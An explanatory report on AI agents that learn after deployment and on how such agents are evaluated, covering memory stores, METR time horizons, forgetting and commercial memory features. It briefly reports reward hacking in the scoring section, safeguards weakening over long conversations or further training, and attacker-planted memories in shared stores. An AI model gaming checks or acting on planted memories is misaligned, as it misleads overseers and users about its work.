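# AI agents that learn after deployment, and how to evaluate them

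## What it means for an agent to learn after deployment

An AI agent is deployed once it is doing actual work, whether inside one company or with the public. It learns after deployment when its experience of that work leaves a lasting change in what it does. Researchers call this continual learning, a term from older work on neural networks that train on one task after another. Evaluators usually test an AI system before release and treat the result as a description of the system people will use, but if the system keeps changing, the result describes only the version first released.

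### A coding assistant at work

A software company might start using a coding assistant in January and still be using it at the end of June. The assistant is built around a model, a neural network that turns an input (here mostly text) into an output. The output depends on the input and on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers whose values come from training.

An agent is a model inside a program that lets it take actions, see the results and act again. A model without such a program can only answer, so a simple chatbot asked why a test might be failing returns a paragraph, and the exchange ends there even if the answer is wrong. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to its coding agent, describes what the agent may do when a developer types "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits the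 code and runs the tests again. Each result goes back to the model as new input, so the edit depends on what the search found.

The harness is the program around the model. It supplies the tools, runs the actions the model chooses and manages the text the model receives. People often use "agent" and "harness" loosely for the same product. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Sebastian Raschka uses "agent" for the decision-making loop and "harness" for the software that supports it.

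A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. In Claude Code, the window holds the conversation, file contents, command output, standing instructions and any notes the harness has loaded. When the window fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A session is one continuous run that shares a context window. If the developer starts a new session on Tuesday instead of reopening Monday's, it begins without Monday's conversation.

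Suppose the assistant's tests fail on Monday, and the developer explains that the tests need a database running on the same machine. Will the assistant start the database on Tuesday without a reminder?

### Four levels of learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) sorts AI systems into four levels according to which part of the system changes with experience. A frozen system carries nothing from one query to the next. The other three levels differ in what changes and how long the change lasts.

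| Level | What experience changes | How long a lesson lasts | The database correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | It does not last | The developer repeats it in every query |
| In-context | The context window | Until the session ends, or a summary drops it | The assistant starts the database for the rest of Monday's session |
| Storage-based | Files or a database outside the model | Until a person or the agent edits or deletes the entry | Tuesday's session can draw on a note about the database |
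| Parameter-based | The weights, or other parameters of the system | Until later training overwrites it, or the developer restores an older version | The assistant starts the database with no note to read |

One product can learn at several levels at once. Claude Code learns in context during a session and also keeps a memory store, a folder of notes that the agent writes for itself. According to Anthropic, the notes cover the user's preferences and corrections, ongoing work, and where to find outside information. At the start of every session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first. The agent opens the longer notes when it needs them. The notes stay until a person or the agent edits or deletes them.

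In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez illustrates the parameter-based level with a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, its weights differ from those of the version that evaluators tested.

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count new versions from the developer, or a user's one-off decision to train a model further on chosen data, as continual learning. Someone makes those changes deliberately and can test the result before anyone relies on it, whereas continual learning happens automatically as a by-product of use.

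### The update rule

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from sequences of professional tasks, puts learning through weights and learning through stored notes into one line:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ (theta) is the model's weights, and s is the stored state, which the harness keeps outside the model from one update to the next and which includes memories and skills (reusable procedures). The experience e is the material from use that is available to learn from, including corrections, rewards, and records of actions and their results. The update procedure U produces the agent's next weights and stored state from its current ones and the experience. The index n counts updates, which need not correspond to days or tasks.

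In the example of Monday's correction, the assistant begins with weights θ₀ and an empty notes folder s₀, and the experience e₀ is the failed test run plus the developer's explanation. A storage-based agent keeps the same weights and adds a note, so it ends up with (θ₀, s₁). A parameter-based agent that keeps no notes ends up with (θ₁, s₀), and an agent that learns both ways ends up with (θ₁, s₁). A frozen system stays at (θ₀, s₀).

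This equation leaves out in-context learning, because changes to the context window don't last beyond the session. Pacchiardi and colleagues include it by using a broader state z, which covers the conversation so far as well as the notes and weights. The system's answer to an input x is drawn from a probability distribution p(· | z, x) over possible answers. In a frozen system z never changes, so the distribution depends only on x.

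U has a subscript n because the update procedure can itself change. An agent's notes can include instructions on how to take notes or check its work, and if it revises those, its next update follows a different procedure. The agent also partly determines its own experience. It chooses which files to open and which commands to run, and users react to what it produces, so its earlier outputs affect what it learns from next. Two copies of the assistant that start with identical weights and empty folders can diverge within weeks.

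### What a single release test takes for granted

Test results for the released version of a system apply to the system people will use only if two assumptions hold, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call temporal invariance and user invariance. Temporal invariance means that the probability of each response to a given input stays the same over time, and user invariance means that it is the same for every user. A frozen model can still give two different answers to the same question because its outputs involve chance.

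In-context learning breaks both assumptions, but only within a session. The assistant's answer at the fiftieth turn depends on the previous forty-nine, which differ for every developer. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite studies in which language models lose ability, or their safeguards become easier to get around, as the conversation grows. Still, each new session starts from the state that was tested, so an evaluator can begin there and test long conversations as well as short ones.

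An agent that stores notes does not fully reset between sessions. Claude Code keeps separate notes for each project and, according to Anthropic, does not share them across machines. Two developers who install the same version on the same day will therefore have different assistants a few months later, and a developer with two projects will have a different assistant in each.

If the vendor trains one central model on everybody's use, the model no longer stays the same over time, but all customers still get the same weights on any given day. If each customer's copy learns separately, the assumption that all customers have the same model fails too, and the number of systems to test grows with the number of customers. The same applies to a memory store, which a company can keep centrally or for each user.

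Not every small change to an agent is important. A note about a database, for example, affects only a few test runs. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish such factual knowledge from a system's behavioural profile, which consists of its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses a dangerous request). A system's trajectory is the path this profile takes as the system accumulates experience. A release test measures the profile at the start of the trajectory, so how well the score holds later depends on how far the profile has moved. Counting new notes or weight updates does not show how far it has moved. Testing again after every update would, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that change often and differently for each user, and they propose studying the trajectories instead.

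### Keeping old knowledge while taking in new

The profile can get worse as well as better. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many abilities. When training adjusts those weights to reduce errors on a new task, it also changes the outputs on old tasks, and if the new data contain nothing about the old tasks, training doesn't correct those changes. The resulting loss of old abilities is called catastrophic forgetting, which *Continual Learning Exam* traces to experiments in 1989. If the company's assistant trained only on the in-house framework through April, it might write that code fluently in May but make mistakes in ordinary database queries that it got right in January.

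The obvious way to reduce forgetting is to limit how much the weights change, but then the assistant learns less. Researchers have looked for ways to retain old skills while giving up less new learning, such as mixing old examples into the new training or protecting the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. Networks can also have the opposite problem, loss of plasticity, in which earlier training leaves them less able to learn later tasks.

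The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and broad initial training have greatly reduced forgetting in today's large models but not eliminated it. Language models already go through several very different stages of training, which could not work if each stage erased the previous one. Wider networks forget less, partly because the adjustments for different tasks overlap less. Even when performance on an earlier task falls, the inner layers often keep the old information, and retraining the output layer can restore the ability fairly easily.

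This is persuasive for training before release, where the data are vast and varied, but learning from use is a harder case. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) points out that a user's preference may arrive in a single message, and that training repeatedly on so little material, all of it narrow, makes a model more likely to lose general abilities. The paper's method updates only selected parts of the model. In its tests on learning new facts, the model learned more with this method than with the methods used for comparison, and its scores fell less on separate tests of general knowledge and common sense.

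*CapTrack* (2026), a framework for evaluating forgetting, finds that earlier studies mostly tracked lost facts and left changes in behaviour and interaction largely unexplored. A report that a model "forgot little" may therefore not cover changes in how polite or cautious it is. Barez argues that further learning could also wear away the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, because that training sits in the same weights as everything else. The essay bases this argument on how the networks work and offers no experiment to show how often it happens.

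Notes have a similar problem. When Claude Code's index file nears its size limit, the harness prompts the agent to merge or drop old entries, any of which might have held the lesson that June's task requires. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents often benefit from records of individual past episodes but do not reliably turn them into stable general lessons. On a stream of ARC-AGI abstract reasoning puzzles, agents that could keep, delete or merge their records kept the originals by default, and they did better than agents that were forced to merge.

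### Do memory files count as learning?

Some researchers would say that an assistant with a folder of notes has not learned anything. Barez restricts continual learning to changes in the weights and treats memory as looking things up. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) compares stored notes to a diary. A lesson written in a diary helps a person only when they consult it, whereas a lesson they have absorbed is available everywhere. By this standard, an agent with thousands of notes is still the novice it was on its first day.

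Xu and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to care. Suppose a job involves k concepts and the agent must know how each pair combines, as with a company's private rules for how any two of its internal tools interact. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. An agent with n of them in its notes gets those right, and on the rest a frozen model, working from the examples it retrieves, reaches an accuracy of at most a. Its overall accuracy is then at most

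n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If a is 60 per cent and the target is 90 per cent, the agent needs three quarters of the pairs, about 3,700, in its notes. A learner that changes its weights could need far fewer examples if the pairs follow a simple rule it can represent. The number it needs depends on how complicated the rule is, not on the number of pairs itself.

The frozen model's disadvantage depends on *a*. If the model can work out the rule from examples in its context window, or if someone has written the rule in the notes, *a* rises to the target and the disadvantage disappears. Xu and colleagues accept this. They say that the results of existing comparisons between the two approaches depend on the task, and they have not run the experiment on a frontier model with equal computing power for both approaches.

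*Memento-Skills* (2026), by contrast, uses "deployment-time learning" for a method in which the agent revises a library of skills after each task but the model's weights never change. It argues that this counts as learning because changes in memory change how the combined system acts. *Continual Learning Exam* and Pacchiardi and colleagues also count changes to memory as learning, alongside changes to weights.

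The wider definition is better for deciding whether January's test still describes June's assistant, because a change to the notes file can make the test out of date just as a change to the weights can. The narrower definition is useful for asking what the assistant can still do without its notes. It also separates learning that is hard to check and undo from learning that is easier to check and undo. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) says external stores are preferred in most deployed agents because knowledge in weights is hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update. If the developer's correction about the database turns out to be wrong, someone at the company can delete it from the notes.

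## How agents are scored on long tasks

Before releasing the coding assistant in January, the vendor would have wanted a score for how good it was. For most of the history of language models, such scores came from lists of questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a late and very hard example, with questions in over a hundred subjects, including classical ballet and aerospace engineering. The model responds to each question with an explanation, an answer and a confidence percentage, and a judge compares the answer with the correct one. In this format the model cannot open a file, run a program or discover that its first idea was wrong.

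Evaluators began giving agents tasks inside working environments to test them on work that mostly involves reacting to results, such as repairing a failing test suite. SWE-bench Verified consists of software problems from large open-source projects such as django, chosen so that a program can check the solution. RE-Bench sets machine learning research problems that run to eight hours. The agent has tools and works until it finishes or reaches its limit on time or tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

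What a score of 60 per cent means on such a benchmark depends on the tasks in it, which differ from one benchmark to the next. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly as models reach the top scores. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed instead measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person.

### METR's time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the horizon as a measure of how difficult a task an agent can complete. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

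The calculation starts with human completion times. The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the longest is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster, which takes a person eight hours. METR had professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and rated each task at the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in 40 and 90 minutes and a third gives up, the rating is √(40 × 90) = 60 minutes. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

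Next, the agent attempts every task several times. METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure. When a task has a graded score, an attempt succeeds only if it reaches a threshold that represents human performance.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The values of h and β are those that best fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50 per cent, so h is the time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

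For example, two published points are enough to recover the curve for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results, reports a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. So h is 137 minutes. Since p is 0.8 at 25 minutes, β × ln(137/25) = ln 4, and β is about 0.81.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
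|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it will care more about GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes than its 50% horizon of 137 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% reliability gives a task length of about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

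An agent with a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest.

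### Where the task set runs out

The original paper found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using an enlarged task set that it introduced in January, METR (2026) estimated that growth has been faster since 2023, with a doubling time of about 131 days.

The numbers for individual models are much less certain than the trend. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file, lists Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at about 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the 12 hours literally. METR needs many tasks that an agent fails to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time,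 and Opus 4.6 failed few. The times humans need for the longest tasks are also most often guesses.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Above 16 hours, a higher estimate is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

METR has since built harder tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented its update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs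 useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks therefore solve only part of the problem, because much long work has no automatic check for success.

Two re-analyses help show how reliable the older numbers are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant of the analysis. The horizons themselves were more sensitive. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that human time tracks difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a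 kink between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase in task length does not mean the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale.

### What a single score hides

Even if the assistant scored 97 per cent on the January test, it could still frequently fail at things it had got right before. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how frequent such lapses are on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts come in families of four close variants.

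The best five of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right when graded on a single try. All five scored 100 per cent when one success in four was enough. They averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed four times out of four, with both the repeated tries and the variants taken into account. The best model reached 92.4 per cent on this strict measure. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Among all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and the strict measure ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

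These error rates are higher than a user would meet on randomly chosen easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Images also account for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and coding assistants rarely have to count objects in images. Occasional errors on steps a model can do still matter in long tasks, because they add up. If a job had 20 steps, each with a 97 per cent chance of going right and no chance of repair, the whole job would succeed only 54 per cent of the time. Real agents can often repair a mistake, and Kwa and colleagues credit much of the growth in time horizons to models that adapt to their mistakes instead of repeating them.

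A passing score can also hide the condition of the work an agent leaves behind. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write a program and then extend it several times as the requirements change. One of its 36 problems begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. The agent must then add support for two more programming languages, searches by code structure, automatic fixes and, at the fifth checkpoint, three further languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it later. At every checkpoint, agents see only the new specification and their own earlier code, not the tests.

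No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed 28.1 per cent of the 196 checkpoints when only the tests for the new checkpoint counted, and 14.8 per cent under the strict rule, which also requires all earlier features to keep working. Newer models would probably do better.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. They gave each function a mass, equal to its number of independent paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. "Structural erosion" is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program is ten functions with 2 paths and 25 lines each, their combined mass is 100, so the program's erosion is 200/300, or 67 per cent. Erosion rose during 77 per cent of the runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated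 or needless, rose in 75.5 per cent. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-written repositories. The human-written code also got worse less often.

As the problems progressed, the rate at which agents passed all the core tests fell from 64.6 to 35.5 per cent, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Later checkpoints may be harder, so bad early code may not explain the whole fall. The decline in code quality is more direct evidence. Instructions to write clean code made the agents' code better at the start, but it then got worse at the same rate. For the company with the coding assistant, a good score on separate tasks in January is therefore weak evidence of how easy its code will be to change in June.

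Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at work that the company's own researchers handed to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to hand over the jobs that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not changed.

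Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data to argue that the charts greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam calculates that, at 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data. The exact ratio is unreliable because it compares an extrapolation with a sample of tasks that employees picked for themselves. It is believable that the charts exaggerate, though, because METR itself reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result rather than relying on an automatic test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

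### Harness, budget and attempts

Each of these scores measures a model in a particular harness, which METR calls a scaffold, and the same model can score differently in another harness. OpenAI found that two API settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in unfamiliar interactive environments. One setting keeps the model's earlier reasoning available to it, and the other turns on compaction, which summarises long conversations. Neither changes the model itself, but both affect what information it can still use late in a long task.

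METR tries out harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability before running the main test. Orlanski and colleagues instead used each provider's own coding tool, reasoning that providers train their models for it and most developers use it. Either choice is reasonable, but a customer who puts the model into their own harness is using a system that neither group tested. Kelly and colleagues avoided this choice by restricting their exam to single replies.

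Budgets matter because an agent that runs out of tokens or time gets the same score as one that could not work out what to do. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. *SlopCodeBench* allowed two hours per run and set no limit on cost. Claude Opus 4.6 spent an average of $3.17 per checkpoint and strictly passed 9.7 per cent of them, while GPT-5.3 Codex spent $0.66 and passed 11.2 per cent. A one-dollar cap would have cut short many more attempts by Opus 4.6 than by GPT-5.3 Codex, and widened the gap between their pass rates.

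The number of attempts can change a score more than either. For example, two imaginary agents might both succeed on half of all single attempts. One has a 50% chance of solving each task. The other resembles GPT-5 on the two-hour tasks. It always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
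|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| A third always, a third never, a third even | 50% | 65% | 35% |

The best-of-four column is the relevant one if a test suite can pick out the attempt that worked. It is less useful to a developer who would have to read all four attempts to find the good one. For an agent that works overnight without supervision, the last column is the relevant one.

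Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. Agents sometimes satisfy the automatic check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches its records for such runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR finalizes their scores.

### The reset between tasks

METR currently runs each task six times independently, starting every run from the same weights and stored state, (θ₀, s₀) in the notation of the update rule. An agent that spends 20 minutes of its first run discovering that a package needs an older compiler will spend those 20 minutes again in the second. This is correct for METR's purpose, because six attempts give a fair estimate of a success rate only if no attempt benefits from another. If lessons carried over between tasks, the score would also depend on the order of the tasks.

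The time horizon leaves out most of what happens to the company's assistant between January and June. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The assistant's half-year is much more like that series, because the assistant does hundreds of jobs of about an hour each. But these jobs are all in the same code, and the later ones could well go faster because of the earlier ones.

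People can work much faster on code they know. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Skill may explain some of the gap, but familiarity with the code must account for a good part. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. The time horizon thus compares agents that are new to the code with people who are also new to it, and an agent that had become as familiar with the code as a maintainer would get no credit for that.

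*SlopCodeBench* comes closer to continuous work because the agent's files persist from one checkpoint to the next. But the agent doesn't keep the earlier conversation, and it starts each new problem in an empty folder, so nothing it worked out while building the search tool can help it with the next program. OpenAI's figures come from agents in daily use, some of which may have had notes from earlier jobs. But any effect of those notes on the rise from March to October would be mixed with the effects of newer models, better harnesses and different choices about what to delegate.

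None of these tests can therefore show whether an agent did better on its tenth task because of the first nine. To measure that gain, an evaluator would have to give the tenth task to two copies of the same agent, one with everything it had stored during the first nine and one with nothing stored, and subtract the second copy's score from the first's. Rising scores over ten tasks in a row would not be enough evidence, because the tenth task might just be easier.

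## Learning from context and stored notes

An agent can use earlier tasks to do better on a later one only if information from them reaches the model. When the weights are fixed, that information has to be text in the context window. The text can already be there from earlier in the session, as in in-context learning, or it can be loaded from a note stored in a file.

### From a correction to a better answer

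Suppose that in February a developer asks the company's coding assistant for January's sales. The assistant finds a database table called "orders", adds up its "amount" column and reports $4,218,000. The developer replies that sales were about $42,000 and that the column stores prices in cents. The assistant divides by 100 and gives the right figure, $42,180.

To get February's figure right in a new session without help, the assistant or its harness also has to decide that the correction is worth keeping, put it into words and save it somewhere that outlasts the session. When the next request comes, the note has to be back in the context window, and the model has to act on it.

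The feedback in this example was unusually good, because the developer explained the mistake. A database returns no error when a total is a hundred times too large. If the developer had fixed the figure in a spreadsheet without telling the assistant, the assistant would have had nothing to learn from.

A saved lesson can also do harm. If the assistant writes "amounts in this database are in cents", it may later divide a shipping-fee column by 100 when that column was already in dollars. Even a note that covers only the right column can become outdated. If the company converts that column from cents to dollars in May, a note that was correct for three months will make every total a hundred times too small. Researchers call this kind of change concept drift.

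*Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), a talk about testing continual learning, uses a similar database migration, in which columns disappear, new names appear and formats change. The agent has to discard what is out of date and keep what still applies. The switch from cents to dollars is harder to detect than a renamed column because the old query still runs instead of failing.

### Keeping the conversation, or a summary of it

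The simplest design keeps the whole history in the context window. The correction stays there word for word, next to the query that prompted it, so the context shows that it concerned one column of one table.

Giving the model the whole history gets slow and expensive as the history grows. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on conversations of about 26,000 tokens. The median answer took 9.9 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for a system that looked up selected memories. Long histories are cheaper with caching, in which the provider reuses its earlier processing of repeated text. But models can use only a limited amount of text well. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) treats attention as a budget and recommends filtering or condensing material before the model receives it.

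*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes harnesses shortening long file listings and test logs before they enter the context window, so the window fills more slowly. Harnesses later compact the context by replacing it with a summary, which can lose details. For example, a summary such as "Produced January sales report; developer confirmed $42,180" is accurate but omits the cents.

A fact is safer in a file than in the conversation. After compaction, Claude Code reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions that developers write, and Anthropic advises users to move instructions there if they exist only in the conversation. Duke University's *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* gives similar advice because people checking an analysis later will struggle to trace a result if the explanation is buried in an old chat.

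### A notepad that the model rewrites

The agent can also keep its own notes. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, for example, the model rewrites all its notes after each task, adding any new lessons.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Context Engineering* that a model rewriting such notes can delete almost all of them in a single step. They used AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday applications such as email and file storage. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent had scored with no notes at all.

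This is only one case, and Zhang and colleagues were presenting a rival method. But the weakness is inherent in the design, because every rewrite passes all the notes through the model and can drop any of them. A line about cents was unlikely to be kept when the notes were cut to 122 tokens.

Claude Code avoids full rewrites by putting each memory in its own file. It also tells the agent not to save anything it can work out from the codebase. If a code comment already gives the unit of "amount" as cents, the agent may save no note, and it then has to read that comment before writing the query to apply the lesson.

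### Automatic extraction and retrieval

In Mem0, a separate process decides what to keep, so the agent does not have to take notes itself. After each exchange, a language model receives the latest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a summary of the whole conversation. The model then lists facts worth remembering, such as "orders.amount stores prices in cents".

The system then uses embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, to find the ten stored memories closest in meaning to the new fact. The model compares the new fact with those ten and chooses one of four operations: add a memory, update an existing one, delete one that the new fact contradicts, or change nothing. When a question arrives later, the system searches the store again and puts the closest matches into the context window.

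The process can delete the old note if the developer mentions the May migration in conversation. Otherwise, no new fact contradicts the note, and it stays. Retrieval can also fail. A request for "April refunds" may resemble a dozen memories about refunds more closely than the one about the orders table, in which case the model never receives the correct note even though it is in the store.

Chhikara and colleagues also built a version that stores facts as a graph of people and things connected by relationships. It marks outdated relationships as invalid but keeps them, which would help a developer who opens a January backup, where the amounts are still in cents.

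### A playbook revised after each task

Zhang and colleagues' Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) keeps the notes as a playbook of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counts of how often it has helped and misled the agent.

ACE gives one model three roles. As the Generator, it attempts the task and marks which playbook entries were useful or misleading. As the Reflector, it studies the record of the attempt and extracts lessons. As the Curator, it turns the lessons into a few new or corrected entries. An ordinary program, not a language model, merges these into the playbook, and a later step removes near-duplicates. Because no step rewrites the whole playbook, one bad update cannot wipe it out.

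An entry about cents might have a dozen "helpful" marks by May. After the migration, its "harmful" count should start to rise, but only if the Generator detects that the totals are wrong.

On AppWorld, an agent that revised its playbook as it worked averaged 56.1 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent without a playbook. Starting with a playbook from earlier practice tasks raised the average to 59.5 per cent. The agent could learn from whether its code ran, so it did not need to see correct answers.

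Results were less reliable when mistakes were harder to spot. On FiNER, a test of labelling figures in financial documents with one of 139 categories, the model scored 70.7 per cent without a playbook. Updating a playbook during the test raised the score to 76.7 per cent when the Reflector had the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3 per cent when it did not. ACE still gained 11 points without the correct answers on a second financial test, which involved calculations. But the sales total looks more like the FiNER case. The query runs, the number is plausible to a model that has no information about the company's size, and ACE may record the method in the playbook as a success.

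### What commercial agents remember

The main products now combine several of these designs. The table is based on the companies' own pages, Anthropic's from November 2026 and OpenAI's from May and June.

| Product | What it stores | Who can read or change it | Where a lesson carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The agent's notes on the user, corrections, current work and outside sources | The user can read, edit and delete the files | Sessions on the same project and machine |
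| Claude Managed Agents | Text documents, up to 10,000 in each store | The developer, and any agent with write access | Every session to which the developer attaches the store |
| OpenAI Codex | Summaries and lasting entries from earlier conversations | The user can inspect the files, but OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits | Later conversations on the same computer |
| ChatGPT | Memories that a background process builds from past chats | The user can review and correct a summary | The same user's later chats |

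None of these features automatically passes one customer's lessons to another. When a user corrects Claude Code, even their colleagues benefit only if someone adds the correction to a shared team file. Helper agents that Claude Code starts for part of a job normally don't receive the main agent's notes either.

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for developers who build their own agents, is the exception because it lets agents share memory. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a developer can attach up to eight stores to a session and make each one read-only or writable. With a shared writable store, one correction about cents can reach every copy of the agent, but so can a mistake or a memory planted by an attacker. The service saves a version after every change, keeps it for at least 30 days, and has a separate function for removing sensitive text from the history. An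 evaluator with access could therefore reconstruct an agent's notes from a particular day last week, which is harder when the agent overwrites plain files.

Anthropic's *Dreams* acknowledges that these stores fill up with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. A "dream" is a background job that reads a store and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a cleaned-up copy. The original stays unchanged, so the developer can compare the two before switching. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an option to update the store automatically, without that review.

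Codex generates memories in the background once a conversation has been idle for a while. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the feature is off by default and was unavailable at launch in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Codex removes secrets from the memories, and users can exclude conversations that drew on web searches or outside tools. An optional extension, Chronicle, builds memories from what appears on the user's screen. OpenAI's *Chronicle* warns that other programs on the computer can read the resulting files.

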